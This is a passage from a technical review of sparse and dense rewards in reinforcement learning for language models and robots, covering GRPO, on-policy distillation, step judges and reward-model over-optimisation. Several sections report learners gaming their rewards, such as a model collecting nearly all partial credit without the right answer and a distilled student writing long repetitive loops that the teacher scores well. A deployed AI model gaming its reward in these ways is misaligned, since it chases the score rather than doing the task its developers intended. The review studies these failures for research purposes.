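Step rewards can introduce new faults, so designers have good reason to leave them out when a learner can learn from the outcome reward alone. How hard it is to learn from such a sparse reward depends largely on how often the learner succeeds before training starts, though the common view is that it's usually too hard.

### When every attempt fails

Many developers train language models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer's advantage is the number of standard deviations by which its reward exceeds the group's average. If one answer out of 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that group.

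Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time. The chance that all 16 attempts fail is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. More generally, if the model succeeds with probability p and writes G answers, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

| Success rate per attempt | Useful groups, 8 attempts | Useful groups, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
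| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 18.3% | 80% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% |

Developers can discard the useless groups and sample more, which is one of several remedies that *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists. At a success rate of 1%, getting one useful group of 16 takes about 108 attempts. At 0.08%, it takes about 1,260, and at zero, more sampling doesn't help.

An all-fail group gives no learning signal only because GRPO scores answers relative to one another. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) instead gives every correct answer a fixed advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. Training on an all-fail group then makes all its answers less likely, and the paper proves that on average this raises p, the chance of a later success. But the size of the effect depends on how strongly p responds to small changes in the model. That response also shrinks towards zero as p does,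 because discouraging one wrong answer helps little when nearly all the alternatives are wrong too.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of problems on which all its attempts failed. This is weak evidence that groups in which every attempt fails hinder training, since a better model would have fewer of them anyway.

### What a pretrained model changes

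A model that chose tokens at random would almost never answer a mathematical question correctly. Pretraining makes correct answers much more likely, and the prompt can also matter a great deal.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) studied a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With a prompt that only described the required format, the model was right 0.08% of the time. It often repeated the question or produced stray web code. At that rate, 200 training steps would use 6,400 groups of eight answers, and only about 40 groups would provide a useful signal.

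Adding three examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%. Hou then trained the model with this prompt, and its accuracy rose from 21% to 47% in one run and from 23% to 50% in another. Both prompts used the same answer check, so the examples made a sparse reward usable without making it denser.

When Hou trained the model on the bare questions, where it began at 0.23%, one run reached 8.9% after 80 steps and the other only 1.3%. On average, fewer than one of the 256 answers in each step was correct, so progress depended heavily on which answers happened to be right. A single run at such a low success rate is therefore poor evidence of how well a reward works.

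An average success rate can also hide many problems that the model never solves. If every question had been equally hard, about 80% of groups would have been useful at the start of Hou's main runs. The actual figures were 72% and 44%.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the beginning of a correct solution on the hardest problems. A longer beginning nearly always raises the success rate, so developers can adjust its length until the model succeeds some of the time. This resembles the corridor curriculum that starts the learner near the goal. The method requires a known solution, but the reward still depends only on the final answer.

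### Robot arms and crystals

In robotics, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, tested the assumption that sparse rewards are impractical. They trained a simulated two-joint arm to move its fingertip to a target, using the same algorithm and settings with three rewards:

- guiding: a penalty equal to the distance from the target, or +1 inside it;
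- contact: +1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere;
- minimum-time: −1 per step until the fingertip reaches the target and almost stops.

Vasan and colleagues ran each version 30 times. Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward. They learned slowest, and with the most variation, with the minimum-time reward. But by the end, the minimum-time agents reached the target about three times as fast as the guiding-reward agents on an easy version of the task, and about twice as fast on a harder one with a smaller target. Even when scored by the guiding reward, the minimum-time agents did about as well on the easy version and better on the hard one.

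Sparsity alone doesn't explain this result, because the contact reward is also sparse and its agents did only about as well as the guiding-reward agents, or slightly better. The minimum-time version also ended each episode when the arm stopped at the target, whereas the other two ran for a fixed 1,000 steps. This gave its agents a direct incentive to stop there, which the others struggled to do. The experiment shows that the arm could learn well without a dense reward, but it changed how episodes ended as well as the reward.

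Vasan and colleagues also looked for a way to predict whether sparse rewards would work. They counted how often an agent moving at random reached the goal in 20,000 steps, and found that agents learned better when the count was higher. The time limit on each attempt affected the count. A short limit may stop the agent before it reaches the goal, while a long one may leave it stuck somewhere unhelpful. Designers can therefore raise the starting success rate by adjusting the limit, without changing the goal.

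The researchers decided from these simulations that ten arrivals in 20,000 steps should be enough. They then trained four real robots from camera images, using only a penalty of 1 per step, and each learned its task within two to three hours.

One arrival at the goal per 2,000 steps can be enough because the algorithm stores and reuses past experience. Each update drew on 256 stored steps, so Vasan and colleagues estimated that about one update in eight would include an arrival. An algorithm that soon discards old attempts learns less from each rare success, so a starting arrival rate that is high enough for one algorithm may be too low for another.

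The 2026 crystal-alignment study, *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar difference in speed but none in final performance. The comparison used five training runs per reward, all on cubic crystals, the easiest of the three types in the study because their symmetry gives the agent several equivalent targets. About 1% of all possible directions lie within the permitted five degrees of a target, so an untrained agent probably finds one by chance fairly often. A sparse reward might do worse on the less symmetrical crystals, which have fewer targets.

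### Bringing rare answers within reach

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether dense rewards could teach language models to produce outputs they almost never produced before training. In one task, the model had to write a particular film quotation. The sparse reward required the exact words, with a deduction for extra text. The dense reward was higher when fewer single-character changes were needed to turn the output into the quotation. If the target were "cat", "cut" would score 0.67 and "dog" would score 0, so wrong answers can still receive different rewards.

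The other task was a single competition mathematics problem. The sparse reward depended on whether the answer was correct. For the dense reward, another language model gave credit for five milestones in the solution, rising from 0.05 for the first to 0.25 for the last. The correct answer earned 1.

| Task and model | Success before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
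| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

Dense rewards helped most when the right output was rare but not absent. Clay and colleagues conclude that a good dense reward can teach behaviour that the original model almost never produces. Their results support this only down to success rates of about 0.3% to 0.5%, and the gain at 0.31% was small. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before training, and neither reward changed that.

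Versions of the models trained to avoid the right output stayed at 0% with both rewards. On the mathematics problem, one of them still raised its average dense reward to about 0.6, the most a solution could earn without the correct answer, so it had apparently learned to collect nearly all the partial credit.

The starting success rate does not fully explain how well a model learns. Qwen2-7B started at 3.52% on the quotation and mastered it with the sparse reward, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.92% on the mathematics problem and reached only 10.2%. The models and tasks differed, and some of the gap may be luck, since Clay and colleagues report no repeat runs.

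They also tried raising the starting rate directly by first training models on the right output. This took Qwen3-1.7B from 0.48% to 14% on the quotation, and the sparse reward then brought it to 98.7%, about twice what the dense reward achieved from the original model. On the mathematics problem, the same approach reached 85.9%, slightly below the 92.2% from the dense reward alone. Putting guidance into the starting policy, as Sutton and Barto advised, can therefore work about as well as putting it into the reward, or better.

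Both methods relied on knowing the solution. The researchers needed the quotation to measure how close an output was to it, and a worked solution to choose the milestones. They also trained and tested the model on the same mathematics problem. The experiment shows that dense rewards can make a known answer much more likely, but not that they help a model solve unsolved problems.

### Training on many problems

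*FLARE* (2026) compares the two kinds of reward on software tasks, where a model may take dozens of steps before its code passes or fails the tests. A smaller model rated how risky each step was, and the researchers added the average of the resulting scores to the pass-or-fail reward. The comparison used the same starting model, data and number of attempts for both rewards.

| Benchmark | Pass-or-fail reward | With added step rewards |
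|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 42.0% | 44.7% |
| SWE-Compass | 24.1% | 28.5% |
| Average | 37.8% | 41.2% |

The gains were largest on the two benchmarks with the lowest pass rates, as one would expect if guidance matters most when success is rare. However, the researchers were testing their own method and gave no margins of error. The earlier audits also found that some tests in benchmarks of this kind accept wrong code.

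FLARE combines the step scores into one number per attempt, so every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. A promising failure can therefore get a higher reward than a hopeless one, but the update cannot target the step that went wrong. The results are stronger evidence for adding information about failed attempts than for rewarding each step separately.

Extra information can also make results worse. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K using three kinds of reward. The *hard* reward gave credit for a correct answer and a small bonus for the right format. The *continuous* reward also depended on how close the number was to the correct answer, how confident the model was, how long its reasoning was and whether the reasoning matched the answer. Two *hybrid* rewards moved gradually from hard to continuous or the reverse.

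The hard reward led to 40% accuracy, the continuous reward to 28% and both hybrids to 33%. With the continuous reward, the model quickly improved on the easier parts, such as confidence, but made little progress in answering correctly. At a success rate of 40%, about 84% of groups of four answers contain both right and wrong ones, so by the end of training the hard reward alone provided plenty of information.

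Sahoo's results give little support for choosing hybrid rewards, although the abstract says they improved speed and stability. One of the two hybrids had the least stable rewards of the four versions, and both hybrids produced less accurate models than the hard reward. The study used one random seed, and with 100 test problems, each accuracy has a margin of error of about nine or ten percentage points.

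Another option is to keep the sparse reward and change the learner. In *HPO*, Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) gave less weight to below-average answers while successes were still rare. On the task of finding faults in 5G networks, their method reached a final reward of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for GRPO. They were testing their own method, and the main comparison used one model with 1.5 billion parameters.

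Their explanation is that failures dominate the updates because they outnumber successes. This is not obviously right, because GRPO's advantages already balance within each group. With one success in 16 answers, the success has an advantage of 3.87, and the 15 failures, at −0.26 each, add up to about −3.87. Still, the weight on below-average answers clearly mattered. Ignoring them gave a final reward of 0.71 and counting them fully gave 0.72, while a fixed weight of 0.6 gave 0.83.

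### Choosing answers and training on steps

Two earlier studies did much to popularise step-by-step feedback for mathematics. According to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), Uesato and co-workers (2022) found signs that step-by-step feedback could catch errors that outcome-based training misses. Lightman and co-workers (2023) then reported that a system using step feedback solved 78% of test questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, well above the result with outcome feedback.

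Lightman and co-workers trained a judge on human labels for individual steps and used it to pick the best of many finished solutions. They did not use its scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their 78% result does not show that step rewards are better for reinforcement learning.

In Hou's experiments, errors in the check reduced the gain from selecting answers much more than the gain from training. The 1-billion-parameter model answered 20.9% of a set of questions correctly on average, but with 32 attempts it produced at least one correct answer to 77.2% of them. Selecting answers with a perfect check would therefore score 77.2% without any training. When Hou made the check give the wrong verdict 10% of the time, selection scored 53.1%, achieving 57% of the possible gain. Training with the same unreliable check kept 91% of the gain from training with a perfect check in one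 run and 106% in the other.

Checking errors harm selection more than training because a single error can decide which answer is chosen. If only one of 32 answers is right, a check with a 10% error rate accepts about three wrong ones, and the system may pick any of them. Training averages over many answers. Right ones earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the model still learns to favour right answers.

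As with weak tests, consistent errors don't average out. When Hou rewarded format alone, the model learned to format 97% of its answers correctly, but its accuracy reached only 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in the other, compared with 44.4% when the exact check provided the reward.

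## How close do practical substitutes come to the ideal?

A perfect check of the final answer is of little use to a learner that almost never passes it. Such a learner needs feedback on how good each step was, which an oracle reward would provide. Nobody knows the true value of each step in an unsolved task, so designers estimate it from something they do have, such as a worked solution, a better model or a record of past attempts. The source largely determines which errors the estimate is prone to.

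### A known solution

The most direct source of a substitute reward is a complete solution, like the walkthroughs that Ammanabrolu and Riedl used to reward correct moves in text games. They kept each bonus below the game's own smallest reward so that no single bonus could outweigh real progress.

The best agent had bonuses, practice on an easier game and facts taken from general guides to text games. It finished *9:05* in about 275 steps, while an agent with only the bonuses took about 1,267. In the first chapter of the horror game *Anchorhead*, an agent without the practice or the facts averaged 6.8 points out of 43 and never finished. It got stuck at a filing cabinet, where the player has to look up a name that has not appeared before, and a bonus for the right move couldn't help because the agent never tried it.

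This reward is easy to learn from but is somewhat less correct. Each bonus is small, but there are dozens of them, so a player who follows most of the walkthrough and never finishes may outscore one who finishes by another route. *9:05* has several endings, and the walkthrough leads to only one.

### A stronger teacher

A walkthrough stops helping as soon as the learner leaves it. *On-policy distillation* avoids this by using one language model, the teacher, to score whatever another model, the student, happens to write:

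1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token itself, given the same preceding text.
3. Each token earns log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).
4. Training adjusts the probability of each token according to its reward.

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6, the reward is −1.79 when the teacher gives it 0.1 and 0.41 when the teacher gives it 0.9. Like A\*, the reward is never positive when averaged over the student's possible choices, and it is zero only when the two models agree completely.

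*On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in which a teacher's penalties resemble an advantage. The student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, when the right answer was zero because they melt. The teacher's largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text. An advantage also penalises a mistake at the point where the learner makes it.

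The guide quotes these results from the developers of the Qwen3 models, measured on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Training | Score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a teacher's answers | 55.0% | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab then raised a similar student from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) counts this as independent confirmation that the method is efficient. However, the company took its figure for reinforcement learning from the Qwen3 report instead of running the comparison itself. The GPU hours also appear to cover only the student's training, not the earlier training of the teacher.

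Thinking Machines Lab calls this reward "unhackable", meaning that a student with a small penalty must be behaving in a way that is desirable by the teacher's standard. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where this property gave little protection, in a reproduced training run where a teacher with 4 billion parameters scored a student with 1.7 billion.

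| Model | Accuracy | Answers that hit the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The teacher rarely wrote long, repetitive answers, but it gave them high scores when the student wrote them, even before training began. A likely reason is that repetition is easy to predict. Suppose an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens earns −0.05 per token, or −50 in total. An answer that falls into a loop and runs to 8,000 tokens might also lose 50 points, nearly all at the start of the loop, and then almost nothing, because the teacher assigns a high probability to further repetition. Its average would be about −0.006 per token, which looks eight times better.

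Cui and colleagues reduced the problem by training only on answers that stayed under the length limit, which raised average accuracy by 3.08 percentage points. Training the student on ordinary examples beforehand also helped, because the student then wrote fewer bad answers for the teacher to favour.

In a more successful run, the student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. Training on the teacher's scores made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but did not enable it to solve new ones. Cui and colleagues gave the original student up to 1,024 attempts at each problem that only the trained student seemed to have solved, and checked the solutions by hand. After these checks, there were no problems left that only the trained student had solved.

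The method also needs a teacher that is better than the student. If the teacher were an exact copy, every token would get a reward of zero, even in a wrong answer. In the successful run, the teacher was a version of the student's starting model that other researchers had already improved by reinforcement learning, so distillation passed on knowledge from that earlier training. A copy of the student can also act as the teacher if it is given extra information. *OPPO* does this with a "self-oracle", which has the correct answer added to its prompt, but this works only for problems with known answers.

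Even a better teacher may favour steps that don't work for a particular student. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the token scores reflect the teacher's local preferences, not whether the answer was right. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) addresses this by weighting each of the teacher's tokens by its advantage under the student's own policy. Suppose the teacher would begin a proof with a shortcut that the student can complete only 20% of the time, while the student's usual approach works 50% of the time. The shortcut has an advantage of −0.3, so training steers the student away from it. This brings the reward closer to the intended objective, but to estimate the advantages, the designers again need outcome rewards and many attempts by the student.

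### The learner's own attempts

Designers without a teacher can use *Monte Carlo estimation*, which estimates the value of a partial solution as the fraction of sampled completions that succeed. If 12 out of 20 completions succeed before a step and 6 out of 20 succeed after it, the step's estimated advantage is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3.

Grading steps by sampling completions can take more computation than expected. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model succeeds about half the time from any position in it. With n completions from each position, the estimated change over one step has a standard error of about 0.71/√n. To detect a step that lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points, the designers might want a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which requires 800 completions per position. They need estimates at ten positions, from the start of the solution to the end of the ninth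 step, so grading the ten steps takes 8,000 completions, or 44,000 steps of new text. Eight completions per position would reduce the total to 440 steps, but the standard error would rise to 25 percentage points, so only serious mistakes could be detected reliably.

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict the values, so they did not have to sample afresh for every solution. They rewarded each step with its advantage under a separate model, the *prover*, in addition to the outcome reward. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any position and a very weak one from almost none, so neither distinguishes good steps from bad. Setlur and colleagues reported that training needed five to six times fewer samples than with an outcome-based reward model, and that accuracy rose by more than 6 percentage points.

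Jia and colleagues proved that accurate advantages preserve correctness, but a step can have a high value without being valid. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) object in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a model may reach the right answer from a wrong step. If a model writes 7 × 8 = 54 and corrects it two lines later, a reward based on advantages barely penalises the mistake.

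This helps explain why judges trained on Monte Carlo labels can do badly on *ProcessBench*, a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Two such published judges had F1 scores of 26.6 and 28.9 out of 100, where a high score requires both finding errors and recognising correct solutions. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with a newer method scored 61.7, but the same model scored 63.8 without that training. These results are a serious problem for designers who want sound reasoning, but matter less to those who want only right answers, since a harmless slip should reduce the learner's reward very little.

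### Outcome labels alone

Fan and colleagues tried to train a judge of individual steps without using step labels as training data. Their judge is a language model that reads a problem and a proposed solution, reasons in writing, labels each step valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the final verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. Training applies the resulting advantage to everything the judge wrote, including the step labels, although nobody checks those. The idea is that examining the steps carefully leads to more correct verdicts, so training will reinforce it.

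Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised the F1 score of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model from 60.3 to 85.2. It scored higher than every other trained judge in the comparison, but below o1-mini, an OpenAI model that scored 87.9 with no special training for the task.

Fan and colleagues also derive a condition for the method to work. They measure uncertainty in *bits*, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and prove that

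information about the steps in the judge's reasoning ≥ U − E − L

Here U is the uncertainty about the verdict before the judge reasons, E is the uncertainty due to the judge's errors, and L is the uncertainty that remains about the verdict once the validity of every step is known. Suppose a solution initially seems as likely to be right as wrong, so U is 1 bit. If the judge gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, E is 0.47. If L is 0.1, the judge's reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If L is 0.6, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

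The bound identifies several ways to fail:

- the judge can guess the verdict from a shortcut, so U is small;
- training doesn't make its verdicts accurate, so E stays large;
- success depends on more than whether each step is valid, so L is large.

A model may also be too weak to express useful checks in writing, which the bound does not cover.

The experiments showed some of these failures. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at verdicts, but its step labels improved only briefly and then got worse. Another judge's step score rose by 13.9 points with written reasoning but only 0.7 without it. On tasks where an agent uses tools, the judges' average gains were between 2.5 and 5.4 points. Such an agent can fail because it never looked something up, even if none of the steps it took was clearly wrong.

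Better step labels also made little difference when the judge chose the best of eight finished solutions. The trained judge's choices were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the same model before training and 78.1% for a perfect selector. These tests measure judging and selection, so it remains uncertain how well the step labels would work as a training reward.

*Reasoning without Regret* (Chitra, 2025) takes a more theoretical approach to turning outcome rewards into step rewards. Its algorithm works backwards from the rewarded end states and spreads their value to earlier steps, so it can ignore much of the search space when only a few end states earn a reward. The efficiency guarantee requires the best action in each state to earn noticeably more than any clearly different action. A plain outcome reward does not meet this condition because every step before the last earns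 zero. The algorithm therefore has to create the required difference between actions as it reshapes the reward.

### Demonstrations and success labels

In robotics, designers can often tell when a robot has completed part of a task. Mu and colleagues used this in DrS to learn a dense reward instead of writing one. For each stage, they trained a classifier to distinguish attempts that got past the stage from attempts that did not. States that resemble those in the more successful attempts get a higher score. Demonstrations can supply early successes, but the method does not require them. The reward for reaching state s′ in stage k is

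R = k + ⅓ tanh(D_k(s′))

where D_k is the classifier's score and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. A state in stage 1 therefore earns between 0.67 and 1.33, and one in stage 2 between 1.67 and 2.33. A state in a later stage always earns more, and the classifier provides guidance within each stage.

Mu and colleagues learned these rewards on one set of objects and used them to train new robots on another. In the largest test, they learned a reward on 74 objects and used it to train a new robot to pick up and move 1,600 others. The learned rewards did about as well as hand-written ones on this task and on turning taps, though not on opening cabinet doors. On all three tasks, they beat a reward based only on the stage number. For the cabinet, the designers had to write only two short checks: whether the robot had grasped the handle and whether the door was open far enough.

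The stages are essential, because the learned reward failed to train new robots when the researchers treated moving an object as a single stage. The method therefore still relies on a person knowing, at least roughly, what progress looks like. The researchers also left out single-door cabinets, because robots could learn to open those from a sparse reward by kicking the side of the door. The comparison therefore covers tasks where guidance was likely to help.

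The formula also rewards the robot at each step for being in a stage, rather than for entering it, so correctness depends on how episodes end. If the robot can remain in the success state, it earns the most reward by staying there. If success ended the episode, a robot that hovered just short of it could collect up to 2.33 per step and would have little reason to finish.

### Human judgement

For tasks such as writing a story, no program can check for success and there may be no agreed stages to reward. Developers instead use a reward model trained on human judgements. The model scores each answer as a whole, so the reward is sparse in time, although different answers usually get different scores.

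*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides a reward model's final score for an answer among the answer's tokens. Each token's share is proportional to its *attention weight*, which shows how strongly it influences the reward model's internal calculation. If the score is 2 and three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they earn 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training.

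They argue that this is a form of potential-based shaping. That is debatable, because the potential in their proof depends on the score of the finished answer, which may still be uncertain halfway through. Even if it isn't, the ranking of answers is safe because the shares add up to 1, so without discounting each answer can keep the same total as before. The method is less successful as an estimate of the advantage, because attention weights are never negative, so even a mistake earns credit if it appears in an answer with a good score.

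Any error in the reward model remains, and training tends to find it. *Over-optimisation* is the point at which further training raises the learned reward but lowers the true one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model in place of human judges, trained others to imitate it, and optimised language models against the imitations. For reinforcement learning, the true score changed roughly as

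d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score peaks and then declines, and by this formula the whole gain has disappeared at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

Developers would need the true score to know when to stop at the peak. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) instead update the reward model during training. In their most effective version, an expert first writes detailed assessments of the language model's outputs, and the reward model learns to reproduce them. The language model trains against this reward for a few hundred steps. The expert then assesses new outputs, the reward model learns from these assessments, and training continues.

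Ye and Benton used strong Claude models as the experts. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. For each method, the table shows how much of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores it achieved, and how many fewer expert assessments it needed.

| Reward model | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
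| Updated by rewriting its instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Updated by further training | 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The expert's written comments mattered more than the scores. A reward model trained only on the scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update, while one trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. Comments show why a story is good or bad, which presumably helps the reward model judge stories unlike those it has seen.

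Ye and Benton also looked for a way to predict whether a reward model would be useful. For a small training step, the expected change in the expert's reward is roughly proportional to

the average of (expert reward × advantage under the learned reward)

Training should therefore help as long as the two rewards tend to favour the same outputs. In practice, this was only a rough guide, since the expert's reward still fell in some later rounds when the two were positively correlated. The correlation also weakened during training, and did so faster for the reward models that were easier to exploit.

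These results come from two tasks with one or two runs per method, and a language model's assessments are probably more consistent than those of human experts. The expert's scores were also an imperfect reward, because the model's outputs lost their variety when it was trained on them for too long. The researchers therefore chose the stopping point by hand. The 100% figure means matching the result of that training, not achieving everything a reader might want from a story.

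### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write the reward. In Eureka, a system that Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, GPT-4 receives the code of a robot simulator and a description of the task, and writes several candidate rewards as short programs. A learner trains on each one. The system measures how well each learner performs the task, then prompts GPT-4 with a summary of the results to get better candidates. Ma and colleagues reported that the resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

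Eureka automates the trial and error that Booth and colleagues saw in human designers. It needs a separate measure of success to choose among candidate rewards, and a search with 16 candidates in each of five rounds takes 80 training runs. Because it tests every reward on one kind of learner, it could also produce the same overfitting that Booth and colleagues found.

Other researchers have given language models a smaller part of the job. Mu and colleagues report that ChatGPT suggested stages very close to their own for all their robot tasks, which could remove some of the remaining human effort in DrS. Ye and Benton used a weaker model as the reward model and had a strong model write its grading instructions, called a *rubric*. The strong model saw ten outputs, each assessed by both an expert and the weaker model, and wrote instructions to bring the weaker model's assessments closer to the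 expert's. They generated many rubrics and kept those that produced the grades closest to the expert's.

Checking agreement takes much less compute than a full training run for every candidate, but it is a weaker test. In the story task, a good rubric helped in the first round, and later rewrites added little. For the experiment plans, repeatedly rewriting the grading prompt did no better than keeping the original. The language model had already learned to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly, and new instructions could not easily change those scores.

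### What each substitute gives up

| Source of knowledge | Main cost | Correctness | Ease of optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known solution | A full solution to each task | Favours one route over others | High near that route, no guidance elsewhere |
| Stronger teacher | Training the teacher first | Limited by the teacher's preferences | Very high if the student sometimes succeeds |
| Learner's own attempts | Many completions for every step | High if the estimates are accurate | High, but poor where success is rare |
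| Outcome labels alone | A few thousand labelled solutions | Good only if steps determine outcomes | Promising, but mainly tested on judging |
| Success labels and stages | Simple checks for each stage | Depends on the stages and how episodes end | High with several stages, failed with one |
| Human judgement | Repeated expert assessments | Falls as training exploits errors | Moderate, usually one score per answer |
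| Rewards written by language models | Many training runs or expert checks | Depends on the measure used to choose them | Often high for the learner used in the search |

Most of these substitutes are least reliable in states the learner has not yet reached. Monte Carlo estimation gives zero everywhere if no completion succeeds. When Mu and colleagues tested a reward learned only from a fixed set of recordings, the robots never succeeded, because they could reach states outside the recordings where the reward was wrong.

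Optimisation also favours answers that the reward model overrates, even when its errors are random. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, and the model's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. The answer with the highest score will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average. With 10,000 answers, that rises to about 3.9. A stronger search can therefore offset the benefit of a more accurate reward model.

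Collecting new data from the learner's current outputs helps with both problems, because it shows designers what the learner now produces and which errors in the reward it exploits. But the corrections always come after some training on the faulty reward, and Ye and Benton found that over-optimisation was difficult to reverse.
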